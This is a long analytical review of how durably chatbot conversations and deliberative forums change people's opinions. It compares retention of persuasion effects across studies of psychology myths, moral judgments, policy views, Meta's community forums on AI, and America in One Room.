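Corbett and Tangen borrowed the design for their experiment on psychology myths, such as the idea that we use only 10% of our brains. They asked 375 people to rate 16 myths from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and picked the one each person believed most strongly. One group discussed that myth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, which argued against it. Another read a textbook-style passage about it, and a control group chatted with the bot about healthcare, pets or firefighters. These are the average ratings among people who answered all four surveys:

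| | Before | Right after | 10 days later | 2 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on the myth | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Chatbot on a neutral topic | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

After subtracting the control group's change, the chatbot's effect was 35 points at first, 29 after ten days and 20 after two months. The retention share was 84% at ten days and 58% at two months. In the first row, which does not subtract the control group's change, belief dropped by 39 points during the conversation and was still 34 points down after two months, which is 88% of the original drop. That percentage overstates how much of the chatbot's effect lasted, because belief in the control group also fell by 14 points over the two months, although nobody had argued against it.

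Regression to the mean probably explains much of the control group's fall, because the researchers had chosen the highest of each person's 16 ratings. The group's belief barely fell in the first few minutes, perhaps because people remembered what they had just said.

The textbook passage had an immediate effect of 27 points, and 47% of that effect remained after two months. By then, the chatbot's lead over the textbook was no longer statistically significant.

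Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, tried to change how people see their own opinions. They had 200 Americans talk with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for 12 minutes about intellectual humility, which means accepting that one's beliefs may be wrong. Another 200 had an unrelated conversation of the same length. Participants then rated themselves on six statements, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong". The conversation about humility raised the average rating by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, and the effect was the same 14 days later.

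Given the margin of error, the effect could have shrunk or grown by about 0.09 points between the two surveys, so the share that remained could be anywhere from about 50% to 150%. It is also unclear whether people became humbler. The chatbot had taught them that humility is a virtue, and the survey then asked how humble they were. Some may have learned which answer sounds better without becoming more willing to change their minds, and they could easily remember that answer for two weeks.

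The smallest study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), reports the most striking result. It had 53 participants, mostly students, recruited at the University of Hong Kong. They rated how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a scale from 1 to 9. After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change their judgment, and for the other four it talked about a neutral topic, so each person served as their own control.

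Teng and colleagues measured how far ratings moved in the direction the bot had argued for, as a proportion of the scale or starting rating. For the acts the bot argued about, this index was 0.087 right after the conversation and 0.158 when 47 of the participants answered again two weeks later. They conclude that the effect grew stronger, but the index for the neutral conversations also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030. The difference between the two went from 0.107 to 0.128, a retention share of 120%, but the sample is too small for this to be evidence of growth.

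This design is particularly vulnerable to regression to the mean. The bot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below, so ratings that drifted back toward the middle by chance would look like persuasion. The neutral conversations are a weak check on this because the researchers averaged high and low ratings together, so drift in opposite directions would cancel out. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean.

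Participants also rated how much punishment each act deserved. The conversations shifted these ratings slightly at first, but the overall effect had disappeared two weeks later. The effect on a closely related question in the same study lasted.

### The results side by side

| Study | Subject | People | Delay | Retention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corbett and Tangen | Psychology myths | 359 of 375 returned | 10 days | 84% |
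| Mahjabin and Baten | Intellectual humility | 346 of 400 answered every survey | 14 days | About 100% |
| Teng and colleagues | How immoral an act is | 47 of 53 returned | 14–16 days | 120% |
| | How much punishment it deserves | Same people | 14–16 days | Not detectable |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British policy | 29,560 in the original experiment | 1 month | 36% and 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Harris or Trump | 84% of about 2,300 returned | Over 1 month | 26% comparing groups; 34% by the researchers' method |
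| Corbett and Tangen | Psychology myths | 326 of 375 returned | 2 months | 58% |
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | 2,190 in the original experiment | 2 months | About 100% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Charitable giving | 2,888 in the original experiment | 4.5 months | Not detectable |
| | British policy, AI persuader | 2,782 returned, across both policy rows | 5–10 months | 14% |
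| | British policy, human persuader | | 5–10 months | 5%, not distinguishable from zero |

*The shares for psychology myths and for the immorality of acts are calculated from the averages in each study.*

### Why the studies disagree

The results differ partly because some researchers waited longer than others to measure attitudes again. The two studies that found the most retention outside conspiracy theories stopped at two weeks, and the study that waited longest found that 14% of the effect remained. But delay cannot explain why conspiracy beliefs stayed lower for two months when effects on policy opinions fell by more than half in one month.

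Sample size only partly explains why some studies find more lasting effects than others. Small studies give erratic estimates of the share of an effect that survives, so a share near 100% from 47 people is compatible with substantial fading. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a small study if it happens to find a lasting effect. But Costello and colleagues had about 2,000 participants and still reported no fading.

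The type of belief fits the pattern better. Conspiracy theories and psychology myths are claims about facts, and the two studies of them found that 58% and about 100% of the effect remained after two months. The studies of policies and candidates found that 26% to 42% remained after about one month. The conversations were fairly similar, since the policy chatbots were also most persuasive when they supplied facts. People may find it easier to remember that a claim is false than to keep a political preference that was based on a set of facts.

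If this is right, a conversation about AI could have a lasting effect on someone's beliefs about data centres' electricity use, but a much shorter one on whether they want the government to restrict data centres. No study in the table measured both a factual belief and a related policy opinion, so this is a guess from comparing different experiments. Those experiments also differ in other ways. Costello and colleagues and Corbett and Tangen recruited people who held a false belief and had the bot respond to each person's own reasons for it. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to the person added less than half a point to the immediate effect, but they did not report whether it made the effect last longer.

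Including a control group can greatly change the retention share. In the study of psychology myths, the share at two months was 88% without a control group and 58% with one. In the study of moral judgments, it was 182% without the neutral conversations as a control and 120% with them. Lin and colleagues' main comparison was between people who had heard opposite arguments, with no neutral group. Their retention share therefore combines the fading of two effects, one for each candidate, and cannot show whether one lasted longer.

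The choice of control does not explain everything, though. Corbett and Tangen used the same neutral topics as Costello and colleagues and still found considerable fading. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found the most fading, also used a neutral chat.

### Why the points do not form a curve

Plotting the retention shares against time would not show how quickly a chatbot's influence fades. Each share comes from different people, who discussed a different subject with a different model, and the researchers did not all calculate persistence in the same way. The line would stay near 100% for two weeks, fall to about a third after a month, rise to somewhere between 58% and 100% after two months, and end at 14%.

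The two studies of British policy are the most alike, but even their results do not fit a constant rate of fading. If 39% of the effect remained after one month and it kept fading at that rate, less than 1% would remain after five months. The later study found 14% after five to ten months. One explanation is that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer. But the later study also used newer models, conversations that were about five minutes longer, and only the most persuasive of the earlier study's strategies. Those conversations may have had a more lasting effect, in which case the two results cannot be combined to show how the effect fades over time.

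Corbett and Tangen avoided this problem by following the same people through several surveys. After ten days, 84% of their chatbot's effect remained. If the effect had kept fading at that rate, about 35% would have remained after two months. They found 58%, which again suggests that fading slows down. But 35% would be an effect of about 12 points, and the confidence interval at two months runs from 10 to 30, so their data also fit a constant rate.

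To measure how the effect changes over time, a study could give everyone in the treatment group the same conversation and randomly assign each person a date for a single follow-up, for example after two weeks, one month, three months or ten months. It would assign follow-up dates to a control group in the same way. Nobody would answer the follow-up questions twice, so earlier follow-ups could not affect later answers, and the follow-up groups would differ only in how long they had waited. If the immediate effects were around 10 points, as in the policy studies, only the later follow-ups would need enormous samples. Even with 2,782 people, Hackenburg and colleagues could only just distinguish the AI's remaining effect from zero.

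## How do views on AI change in deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies?

People who deliberate about AI tend to become slightly more positive about it, but less willing to let it act without their permission. The best-documented cases are forums on chatbots, AI agents and smart glasses that Meta has run with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Other deliberative polls have covered a state law in Colorado and public-sector AI in Norway. The published results of the Meta forums compare one survey before the event with one after it. This can show an immediate effect, but measuring what share of that effect lasts would require a third, later survey.

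### The 2023 forum on chatbots

The forum on chatbots followed the usual format of a deliberative poll and took place online on 28 and 29 October 2023, with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants met by video, separately for each country, to discuss 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat their users, such as whether a chatbot may draw on past conversations or imitate a human without saying so. Participants and a control group of 1,108 people answered the same two surveys. According to *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), participants took the second survey after the final expert panel, when the arguments were still fresh.

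*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share of participants who saw AI as having a positive impact rose after the forum, from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States, from 56.4% to 61.0% in Germany, from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain and from 77.6% to 81.7% in Brazil. The comparison with the control group left out this question, so the discussions may not account for all of the change. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar also rose between the two surveys, from 59.5% to 71.3%, and finding a chatbot useful may have improved some participants' view of AI regardless of the arguments they heard.

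For 36 questions about the proposals, Chang and colleagues did subtract the control group's change. The table shows how this affects the result for one proposal, that chatbots should use a person's past conversations even if that person does not know. Participants rated it from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

| Country | Participants' change | Control group's change | Effect of the forum |
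|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46* |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

*\* Not statistically significant. Effects may differ from the subtraction by 0.01 because of rounding.*

Support for the proposal fell about as much among German and American participants as among Brazilians, but it also fell among Germans and Americans who had not deliberated, which accounts for half of the change in Germany. Comparison with these control groups matters even more for the proposal that chatbots should be as humanlike as possible without informing the user. Participants' support for it fell significantly in all four countries, but the fall was significantly larger than the control group's only in Brazil.

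Of the 36 questions, 11 showed a significant effect in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States. In total, 30 of the 144 comparisons were significant, compared with about 7 expected by chance if deliberation changed nothing. The forum clearly had some effect, though the American result on its own is not much stronger than chance would produce. The best evidence that the American changes are real is that the two largest privacy effects went in the same direction in the other three countries. In all four, participants became less willing to let chatbots use past conversations secretly, and more willing to allow it if users knew and could delete their history.

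Deliberation had no significant effect in any country on views about whether chatbots should be inoffensive by default, or whether they should use people's online activity to personalise their answers, with or without permission. Chang and colleagues argue that these stable opinions deserve attention too, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. That is reasonable for the group as a whole, but individuals may have changed their minds in opposite directions, leaving the average about the same.

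The significant effects ranged from 0.4 to 1.1 points, or 4% to 11% of the scale, excluding a multiple-choice question about how often a bot should identify itself. Reading a paragraph about AI's energy use or spending a few minutes with a persuasive chatbot can shift average answers by as much. But those messages all push in one direction. Briefing materials with arguments on both sides can move people in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged.

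The forum's effects also differed in direction between countries. Support for having chatbots present the views of international organisations, even where these conflict with local views, fell in Brazil and rose in Spain. The forum had a negative effect in Brazil and a positive one in Germany on support for letting people use AI to manage their relationships without telling the other person. German participants' average rating of this proposal fell slightly, from 3.16 to 3.04. The effect is counted as positive because the control group's rating, which started higher, fell further, from 3.88 to 3.31.

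The German comparison is less reliable because its two groups differed significantly on 13 of the 36 questions before anyone had deliberated, compared with one to three questions in the other countries. Subtracting the control group's change from the participants' change assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed equally, which is less likely when they begin with different opinions. The largest German effect, a one-point rise relative to the control group in support for using national organisations as sources, also depends on this assumption, since about half of it comes from a rise among participants and half from a fall in the control group.

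Uneven participation could bias the results in every country. The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,000 people, a third of whom were interested in taking part. According to Goyal and colleagues, people were randomly assigned to be invited or to join the control group. But only 39% of those invited took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. The analysis therefore compares the keenest invitees with most of the control group. Comparing everyone invited with everyone in the control group would have avoided this problem, but among those invited, the organisers sent the second survey only to people who had attended.

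### Later forums on agents and glasses

The next forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Nearly 900 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) lists a control group of 1,033 people, who answered surveys before and after the event. A forum in November 2025 discussed glasses with built-in AI that can record and interpret what the wearer sees. It had 319 American participants, and a parallel forum in India had 250, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*.

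In its report on the American glasses forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) also gives the share of people at each forum who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives. These are the figures for 2024 and 2025:

| Country | Year | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2024 | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.7 |
| Nigeria | 2024 | 77.2% | 88.7% | +11.5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2024 | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8.4 |
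| South Africa | 2024 | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1.1 |
| Turkey | 2024 | 76.0% | 87.8% | +11.8 |
| United States | 2025 | 38.2% | 47.2% | +9.0 |

Including the four countries from 2023, the share rose in all ten samples, which is unlikely to be random variation. But these are raw changes, and a shared flaw, such as a wish to please the organisers, could have raised all ten. The rise also looks small next to the difference between the two American samples. Americans who had finished deliberating in 2025 were less positive about AI than Americans who had not yet begun in 2023.

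Opinions on narrower questions changed less consistently from one forum to the next. In 2023, agreement that people will feel less lonely with AI chatbots rose by 11 points in Spain, 8 in Germany and 6 in the United States, and hardly changed in Brazil. In 2024, approval of a similar statement about AI fell, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a brief from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab. The countries and the technology under discussion both differed, so either could explain the reversal.

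The Americans who discussed AI glasses became more positive about AI in general but also more supportive of restrictions on the glasses. Opposition to glasses that automatically determine when to record rose from 55% to 73%. Support for having no rules on their use in public fell from 36% to 24%, and support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 63% to 80%. A follow-up survey would need to ask about both general attitudes and rules, since positive views of AI could fade while support for rules persists, or the reverse.

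The discussion did not persuade participants overall that the government should write those rules. Their average rating of the proposal that governments should decide how people use AI glasses in public was 4.05 out of 10 before the event and 4.25 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share who supported the proposal rose from 32% to 39%. This is compatible with the nearly unchanged average because the average excludes people who answered "don't know" or gave no answer, and their share fell from 11% to 3%.

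Changes in deliberative poll percentages can come from undecided people taking a side as well as from people switching sides. Opposition to glasses that decide for themselves when to record grew by 18 percentage points, while support fell by only 2, "don't know" answers by 9 and middling answers by 6. On balance, the discussion persuaded few supporters to switch sides and mostly helped undecided people take one. On the question about workplaces and schools, by contrast, support grew by 18 points and opposition fell by 12.

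Deliberation seems to help people form opinions. Goyal and colleagues found that "no opinion" answers in the 2023 forum fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants, while the control group's share stayed at about 8%. Whether these new opinions last is a separate question from whether changed opinions last, because people who had no earlier view have none to revert to. If they lose the new opinion, they either return to "don't know" or pick up a different opinion from something they read later.

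The glasses forum had a control group that answered both surveys, but the lab's report compares the groups only before the event, so all of these are raw changes. The lab also found that participants learned some terms better than the underlying technology. The share who could identify a correct description of "frontier AI" rose from 51% to 79%, but the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%.

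In the same month, Meta joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft in an industry-wide forum on AI agents, with 503 participants from India and the United States. Participants favoured agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they were more open to letting agents act alone if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve the final step. Meta and Stanford both summarise these findings without before-and-after figures, so it is unclear how many of these views participants already held before the forum.

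Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* says the industry-wide forum aimed to capture informed opinion that could provide "durable steers" for a fast-changing field. A survey at the end of an event cannot establish whether those opinions last. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, has announced another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies and a broader agenda. If the organisers kept in touch with the participants and the control group, a third survey a few months later would cost little compared with the event.

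### The poll on the Colorado AI Act

In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on the main proposals in Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Colorado passed the act to regulate systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or insure. It required companies that used such systems to tell consumers, guard against discrimination, assess the systems' impact and adopt a policy for managing risks. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal duties of the companies that build and use these systems.

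The Colorado groups are too small to detect most expected changes. In the 2023 forum, the pattern of significant results implies that individual changes in rating had a standard deviation of about 3 points. If the same was true in Colorado, the margin of error for the difference between 52 participants and 67 controls would be about 1.1 points. Only one of the 144 effects in the 2023 forum was larger than that. The national groups would have a margin of about half a point, which is small enough to detect the larger effects but not the typical ones.

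Colorado replaced the law before it took effect. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and the governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, seven months after the poll. The new law's duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Like the old law, it requires companies to tell people when they use automated technology for important decisions about them. Anyone who receives an unfavourable decision can ask for their personal data, correct errors in it and have a human review the decision.

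Colorado's replacement AI law no longer requires companies to assess the impact of their systems or keep a risk management policy. It also drops the specific duty to avoid discrimination by algorithms and relies on the state's existing discrimination laws instead. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override the new law (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected the new law to take effect on 1 January (*A view from DC*, 2026).

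A new survey of the participants would be harder to interpret than one about older policy questions, because some of the requirements they discussed are no longer in the law and there have been months of public argument about them. A person who supported impact assessments in October 2025 and is lukewarm today may have returned to an earlier opinion, or may have since heard why the legislature dropped them. Comparing participants with the control group would help distinguish these explanations.

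### People change places even when averages do not

Goyal and colleagues measured opinion mixing, their term for changes in opinion that don't show up in averages, by checking whether people kept the same positions relative to one another.

Suppose three people rate a proposal before and after a discussion that could go in either of two ways:

| | Before | After discussion A | After discussion B |
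|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Carla | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Kendall's tau | | 1 | −0.33 |

After discussion A, Ana and Carla have moved toward the middle, but Carla is still the most favourable and Ana the least. After discussion B, Carla has gone from the most favourable to the least. The average is 5 in each case. Kendall's tau, in the last row, is the number of pairs of people whose ratings stayed in the same order, minus the number whose order swapped, divided by the total number of pairs. A tau of 1 means that nobody changed places, and 0 means that as many pairs swapped as kept their order. In discussion B, one pair kept its order and two swapped, so tau is (1 − 2) ÷ 3, or −0.33.

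In the 2023 forum on chatbots, the median tau across 44 questions was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for the control group. Participants had the lower tau on 41 questions, so their order relative to one another changed more than it did among people who had not deliberated. In a larger 2022 forum on the metaverse, a term for shared online spaces, participants had the lower tau on 69 of 71 questions. These results are stronger evidence that deliberation affects opinions than the few changes in average opinion.

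The extra mixing is small, however. About 34% of pairs swapped places among people who spent a weekend deliberating (a tau of 0.327), compared with about 31% among people who just answered the same questions twice (a tau of 0.385). Most of the reshuffling in a deliberative poll would have happened anyway, partly because people do not always give the same answer on different days.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra mixing reflects real reconsideration, since people who merely drift toward the group's average would keep their places in the ranking. This is plausible, but random answers would also lower tau. If a weekend of pros and cons left some people unsure of their views, their second answers might be less stable than their first. Two surveys cannot distinguish these explanations, but a third could. People who had really reconsidered would give answers closer to their second rating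 than to their first, while people answering at random around an unchanged opinion would be about equally close to both.

In the same data, deliberation did not always bring participants' views closer together. In the 2023 forum, the variance of their ratings, a measure of how far apart they are, fell by a median of 9.3%. It also fell by 5.8%, more than half as much, in the control group, which answered the survey twice without deliberating. In the 2022 forum, participants' ratings became more spread out on 28 of the 71 questions, compared with 2 in the control group.

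Goyal and colleagues studied small-group discussions at a 2021 event on political, climate and economic reforms in the United States, for which they could match transcripts to survey answers. They used a language model to rate 6,232 statements on how far each supported the proposal under discussion, whether it gave examples or anecdotes, and whether it introduced new ideas. Groups that heard more supportive statements moved further toward the proposal, especially when speakers backed up their views. New ideas made no detectable difference. Even participants who had said nothing about a proposal moved in the direction of what they heard.

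This does not prove that the statements changed people's minds. Participants had read the briefing materials beforehand, and some may already have changed their opinions and then said so in the discussion. The event had no control group, and many Americans already had views on its subjects. Still, the result for silent participants is hard to explain as people talking themselves into a position.

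### Citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies on AI are smaller than deliberative polls. The one in French-speaking Switzerland in 2025 had 40 members and produced 20 proposals. The proposals do not show how far anyone's opinion moved, because they do not record what members thought at the start.

The organisers of Belgium's 2024 assembly measured members' attitudes before and after it. But they had no control group, so the effect of news about AI in the weeks between meetings could be mistaken for an effect of the assembly.

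A simple before-and-after comparison can be misleading. In the 2023 forum, the control groups did nothing but answer two surveys, yet their ratings changed significantly in 13 of the 144 comparisons, by as much as 0.58 points.

The small size of citizens' assemblies adds to the uncertainty. Suppose that 16 members of a 40-person assembly change their answer to a question, 12 becoming more favourable and 4 less. If each of the 16 had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time. A follow-up survey would have fewer respondents. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes a national deliberation in which only 271 of the 570 people in the treatment and control groups completed even the survey after the event. An assembly of 40 that lost members at that rate would have 19 left.

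At the 2025 assembly in Liverpool, most members became more positive about AI, but the group also became more divided. Both could happen if most people moved up the scale and a minority moved down it. The positive shift has several possible explanations, including a wish to be polite to the hosts. The increased division is harder to dismiss, even in a small group, because answers normally become less spread out when people repeat a survey. In the control groups of the 2022 and 2023 forums, answers became more spread out on only 3 of 115 questions.

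A follow-up in Liverpool would need to report results for the enthusiasts and the sceptics separately. If only the enthusiasts returned to their earlier views, the average would fall, making it look as though the assembly's effect had worn off for everyone.

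## Do opinions changed by deliberation hold months or a year later?

Policy opinions that change during deliberation usually move back, partly within three months and often almost entirely within a year. Gains in knowledge and in people's confidence in their own political opinions have lasted longer in some studies. The evidence comes from deliberation on subjects such as immigration, voting rules, the euro and wealth taxes. Researchers have followed up few deliberative events of any kind.

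### America in One Room

Fishkin and colleagues followed up the participants in America in One Room, a 2019 weekend of deliberation in Dallas, and its control group. They focused on the 26 policy proposals that most divided the parties. On each, at least 15% of Democrats had started at one end of a 0-to-10 scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other. In each party, most of those who took a side were on the same side as the group at their party's end.

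By the end of the weekend, the two parties' average ratings had moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals. Republican support for reducing the number of refugees fell from 66% to 34%, and Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 83% to 59%, according to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022).

To follow opinions over time, the researchers combined each person's 26 ratings into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On average, participants moved right on the economy and left on immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy, so the overall score moved left.

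Ten months later, in July 2020, participants had moved much of the way back to their original positions. Their average score still differed from its starting point by more than chance would explain, but when the researchers subtracted the control group's change over the same period, the effect of the weekend seemed to "wash out". The average could hide lasting changes on a few proposals, but it shows no sign of a general one.

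The ten months were also a hard test of whether the changes would last, because participants had gone home to a bitter presidential campaign and then a pandemic. Fishkin and colleagues argue that deliberation is not undermined as a way of consulting the public if people return to their earlier opinions, but they accept that this is a problem for anyone hoping to make society as a whole more deliberative.

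### The election a year later

In October 2020, the researchers asked both groups how they intended to vote. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points in the control group and by 28.2 points among the people who had deliberated. This was surprising because political scientists generally find votes harder to change than policy opinions, and the participants' policy opinions had largely returned to what they were before the deliberation.

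Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening". Compared with the control group, participants followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. The differences were largest among people who had started with policy scores between 3 and 5, slightly left of centre, and had been less engaged than people with stronger views. Many of them presumably already agreed with Biden more than with Trump, and deliberation may have made them more likely to vote that way. Consistent with this, policy scores predicted votes better among participants than in the control group. A weekend of deliberation could therefore change someone's vote a year later without permanently changing their policy views.

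The researchers also estimated how much each part of this awakening contributed to the effect on voting. In the October survey, how closely people followed the campaign, how confident they were in their opinions and how much they knew about politics helped to explain whether they intended to vote, but not whether they chose Biden. Moving left during the weekend did help to explain that choice, raising the probability of a Biden vote by about 2 percentage points overall and by about 6 points among people who had started between 3 and 5.

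Biden's lead was 24 points larger among participants, so his share of the vote was roughly 12 points higher. A 2-point effect accounts for about a sixth of that difference. The 2-point estimate also assumes that nothing else affected both how people's opinions moved in Dallas and how they voted. Someone who was already drifting toward the Democrats in 2019 might have changed their opinions in Dallas and voted for Biden because of that drift.

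### Who took part and who stayed

People who spend four days discussing politics with strangers may differ from people who only answer surveys. The two leads are also levels of support rather than changes in support, so if participants already preferred Biden more than the control group did, part of the gap existed before the weekend.

To test this, Fishkin and colleagues used the control group to model how people's 2019 characteristics, including their party, policy score and opinions of Trump and Biden, predicted their 2020 vote. They then applied the model to the participants. Its predictions were about right for most of them, but it underestimated support for Biden among people who had started between 3 and 5. Differences recorded in the 2019 survey therefore cannot explain those people's votes. But because the model predicted most other participants' votes well, some of the 24-point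 difference may have existed before anyone deliberated.

Before the weekend, the two groups did about equally well on five of seven political knowledge questions and had similar opinions of people who strongly disagreed with them. These checks are useful, but they cannot show whether the people who went to Dallas were more open to changing their minds.

Attrition does not seem to explain the gap either, because the groups' differences in age, education, party and other characteristics stayed about the same from one survey to the next. That comparison would not show, however, whether participants who had moved left were more willing to answer again than those who had not. The researchers also checked whether deliberation had made people judge the government's handling of COVID-19 more harshly, but participants and controls who had started with similar policy views rated it the same.

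The evidence on turnout is mixed. Participants who started between 3 and 5 were 6.4 points more likely to intend to vote than similar people in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Official records were broadly consistent with the researchers' account of why people voted, though they show only whether someone voted, not for whom. Deliberation probably changed some votes, but fewer than the raw gap suggests.

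### Three months after a poll on voting rules

A later America in One Room event covered how the United States runs its elections. More than 500 people deliberated online for a weekend or the equivalent, then answered the questions again about three months later. The table shows results from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's summary of the follow-up, *America in One Room*.

| Percentage who | Before | Right after | Three months later | Share of the raw change that remained |
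|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility | 49 | 72 | 59 | 43% |
| Want everyone who wishes to vote to be able to | 75 | 92 | 85 | 59% |
| Would restore felons' voting rights on release from prison | 50 | 65 | 58 | 53% |
| Support ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44 | 53 | 49 | 56% |
| Would audit a random sample of ballots | 57 | 64 | 64 | 100% |
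| Would keep single-member districts | 46 | 40 | 39 | 117% |
| Want non-partisan chief electoral officers | 49 | 54 | 54 | 100% |

Support for restoring felons' voting rights rose by 15 points and was still 8 points up after three months, so 53% of the raw change remained. The retained share depends on the control group. With no change in that group over the weekend, the share would be 33% if support there had risen by 3 points three months later, or 73% if it had fallen by 3 points.

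The lab's summary does not give the control group's figures, but it states that every change it reports on a policy proposal was still statistically significant after comparison with the control group. Movement in the control group therefore cannot explain the whole 8 points. Some of the effect on felons' voting rights lasted, and about half is a reasonable guess.

Because of that test, the table may also overstate how much of the changes lasted. The larger changes lost about half their size, while the three smallest did not shrink. But a small change that faded would no longer have been significant after three months, so the lab would have left it out. The rows near 100% may therefore be the small changes that happened to last.

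Several differences could explain why these opinions held better than those in the 2019 poll. The researchers followed up after three months instead of ten, and the subject was voting rules instead of issues such as immigration and taxes. The 2019 result also covers all 26 of the most divisive proposals, including those on which no change lasted.

Stanford's lab also followed up America in One Room: The Youth Vote, a July 2024 event for more than 400 first-time voters. Siu's conference abstract, *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, reports "some persistent opinion changes" in surveys before and after that year's election. The topics included social media regulation, and participants remained aware of the trade-offs in using AI to moderate content, which is the closest any of these follow-ups comes to AI. The abstract gives no figures.

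### Deliberative polls in Europe

In late May 2009, 348 people from across the European Union spent three days near Brussels discussing immigration and climate change. They became more liberal on immigration, greener and more favourable to the EU. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, compared their answers from April and August with those of a control group of 729 people who had not attended. Average opinion changed significantly on a wide range of questions among participants, but not in the control group. This means an effect lasted for more than two months. The control group was not surveyed at the time of the event, so the study has no properly controlled measure of the immediate effect to compare with the later one.

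A Danish poll in 2000 shows how much the choice of starting point can matter. A total of 364 people deliberated for a weekend before the country's referendum on the euro, and 355 of them answered again about three months later. Andersen and Hansen (2002), in *Deliberativt demokrati og den nationale folkehøring om euroen*, give average agreement with two central arguments, on a scale from 0 to 100:

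| Joining the euro would | At recruitment | On arrival | At the end | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help Danish business | 72 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| Damage the Danish welfare state | 35 | 45 | 43 | 39 |

On business, the 5-point rise during the weekend had disappeared after three months. On the welfare state, most of the change came before the weekend, when participants had briefing materials at home and the referendum campaign was under way. Agreement rose by 8 points between recruitment and the end of the weekend, and half of that rise remained at the follow-up. Compared with its level on arrival, agreement was 2 points lower at the end of the weekend and 6 points lower at the follow-up, so a retention share calculated from arrival would be 300%, which is meaningless.

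Many participants also changed sides after going home. On the welfare question, 10% switched between agreeing and disagreeing during the weekend, and 13% did so in the next three months. The referendum took place in those three months, and the researchers had interviewed a comparison group only once, around the time of the weekend, so they could not separate the fading of the weekend's effect from the effect of the vote.

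The most discouraging results come from Kaposvár, Hungary, where 108 people discussed unemployment, the economy and the EU in June 2008. Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy-Schlemmer (2015), in *Temporary and Lasting Effects of a Deliberative Event*, interviewed 90 of them again in August 2009, along with 96 people who had been interested in the event but had not attended. Support for paying benefits to everyone in need rose from 53% to 80% at the event, but fell back to 59% fourteen months later. The share who thought the government had a duty to provide jobs for all fell from 38% to 17%, then rose to 43%, higher than at the start.

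The researchers asked 20 such questions. Opinions on six changed at the event but later went back, and opinions on three changed and stayed changed. On two of those three, the control group had moved in the same direction, so the event was probably not the reason. The third question was about the share of taxes that people wanted the EU to distribute. Participants raised it from 10% to 23% at the event and still wanted 19% in 2009, while the control group's answer rose only from 15% to 16%.

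Lengyel and colleagues also conclude that deliberation had a lasting effect on views of the open market, because the control group turned against the open market while participants did not. That makes two lasting effects in 20 questions, the number expected by chance alone at the 10% significance level the researchers used. The participants' change on EU taxes, however, was significant at a much stricter level. When the researchers added up how far each person's answers had moved in either direction, participants had changed no more than the control group.

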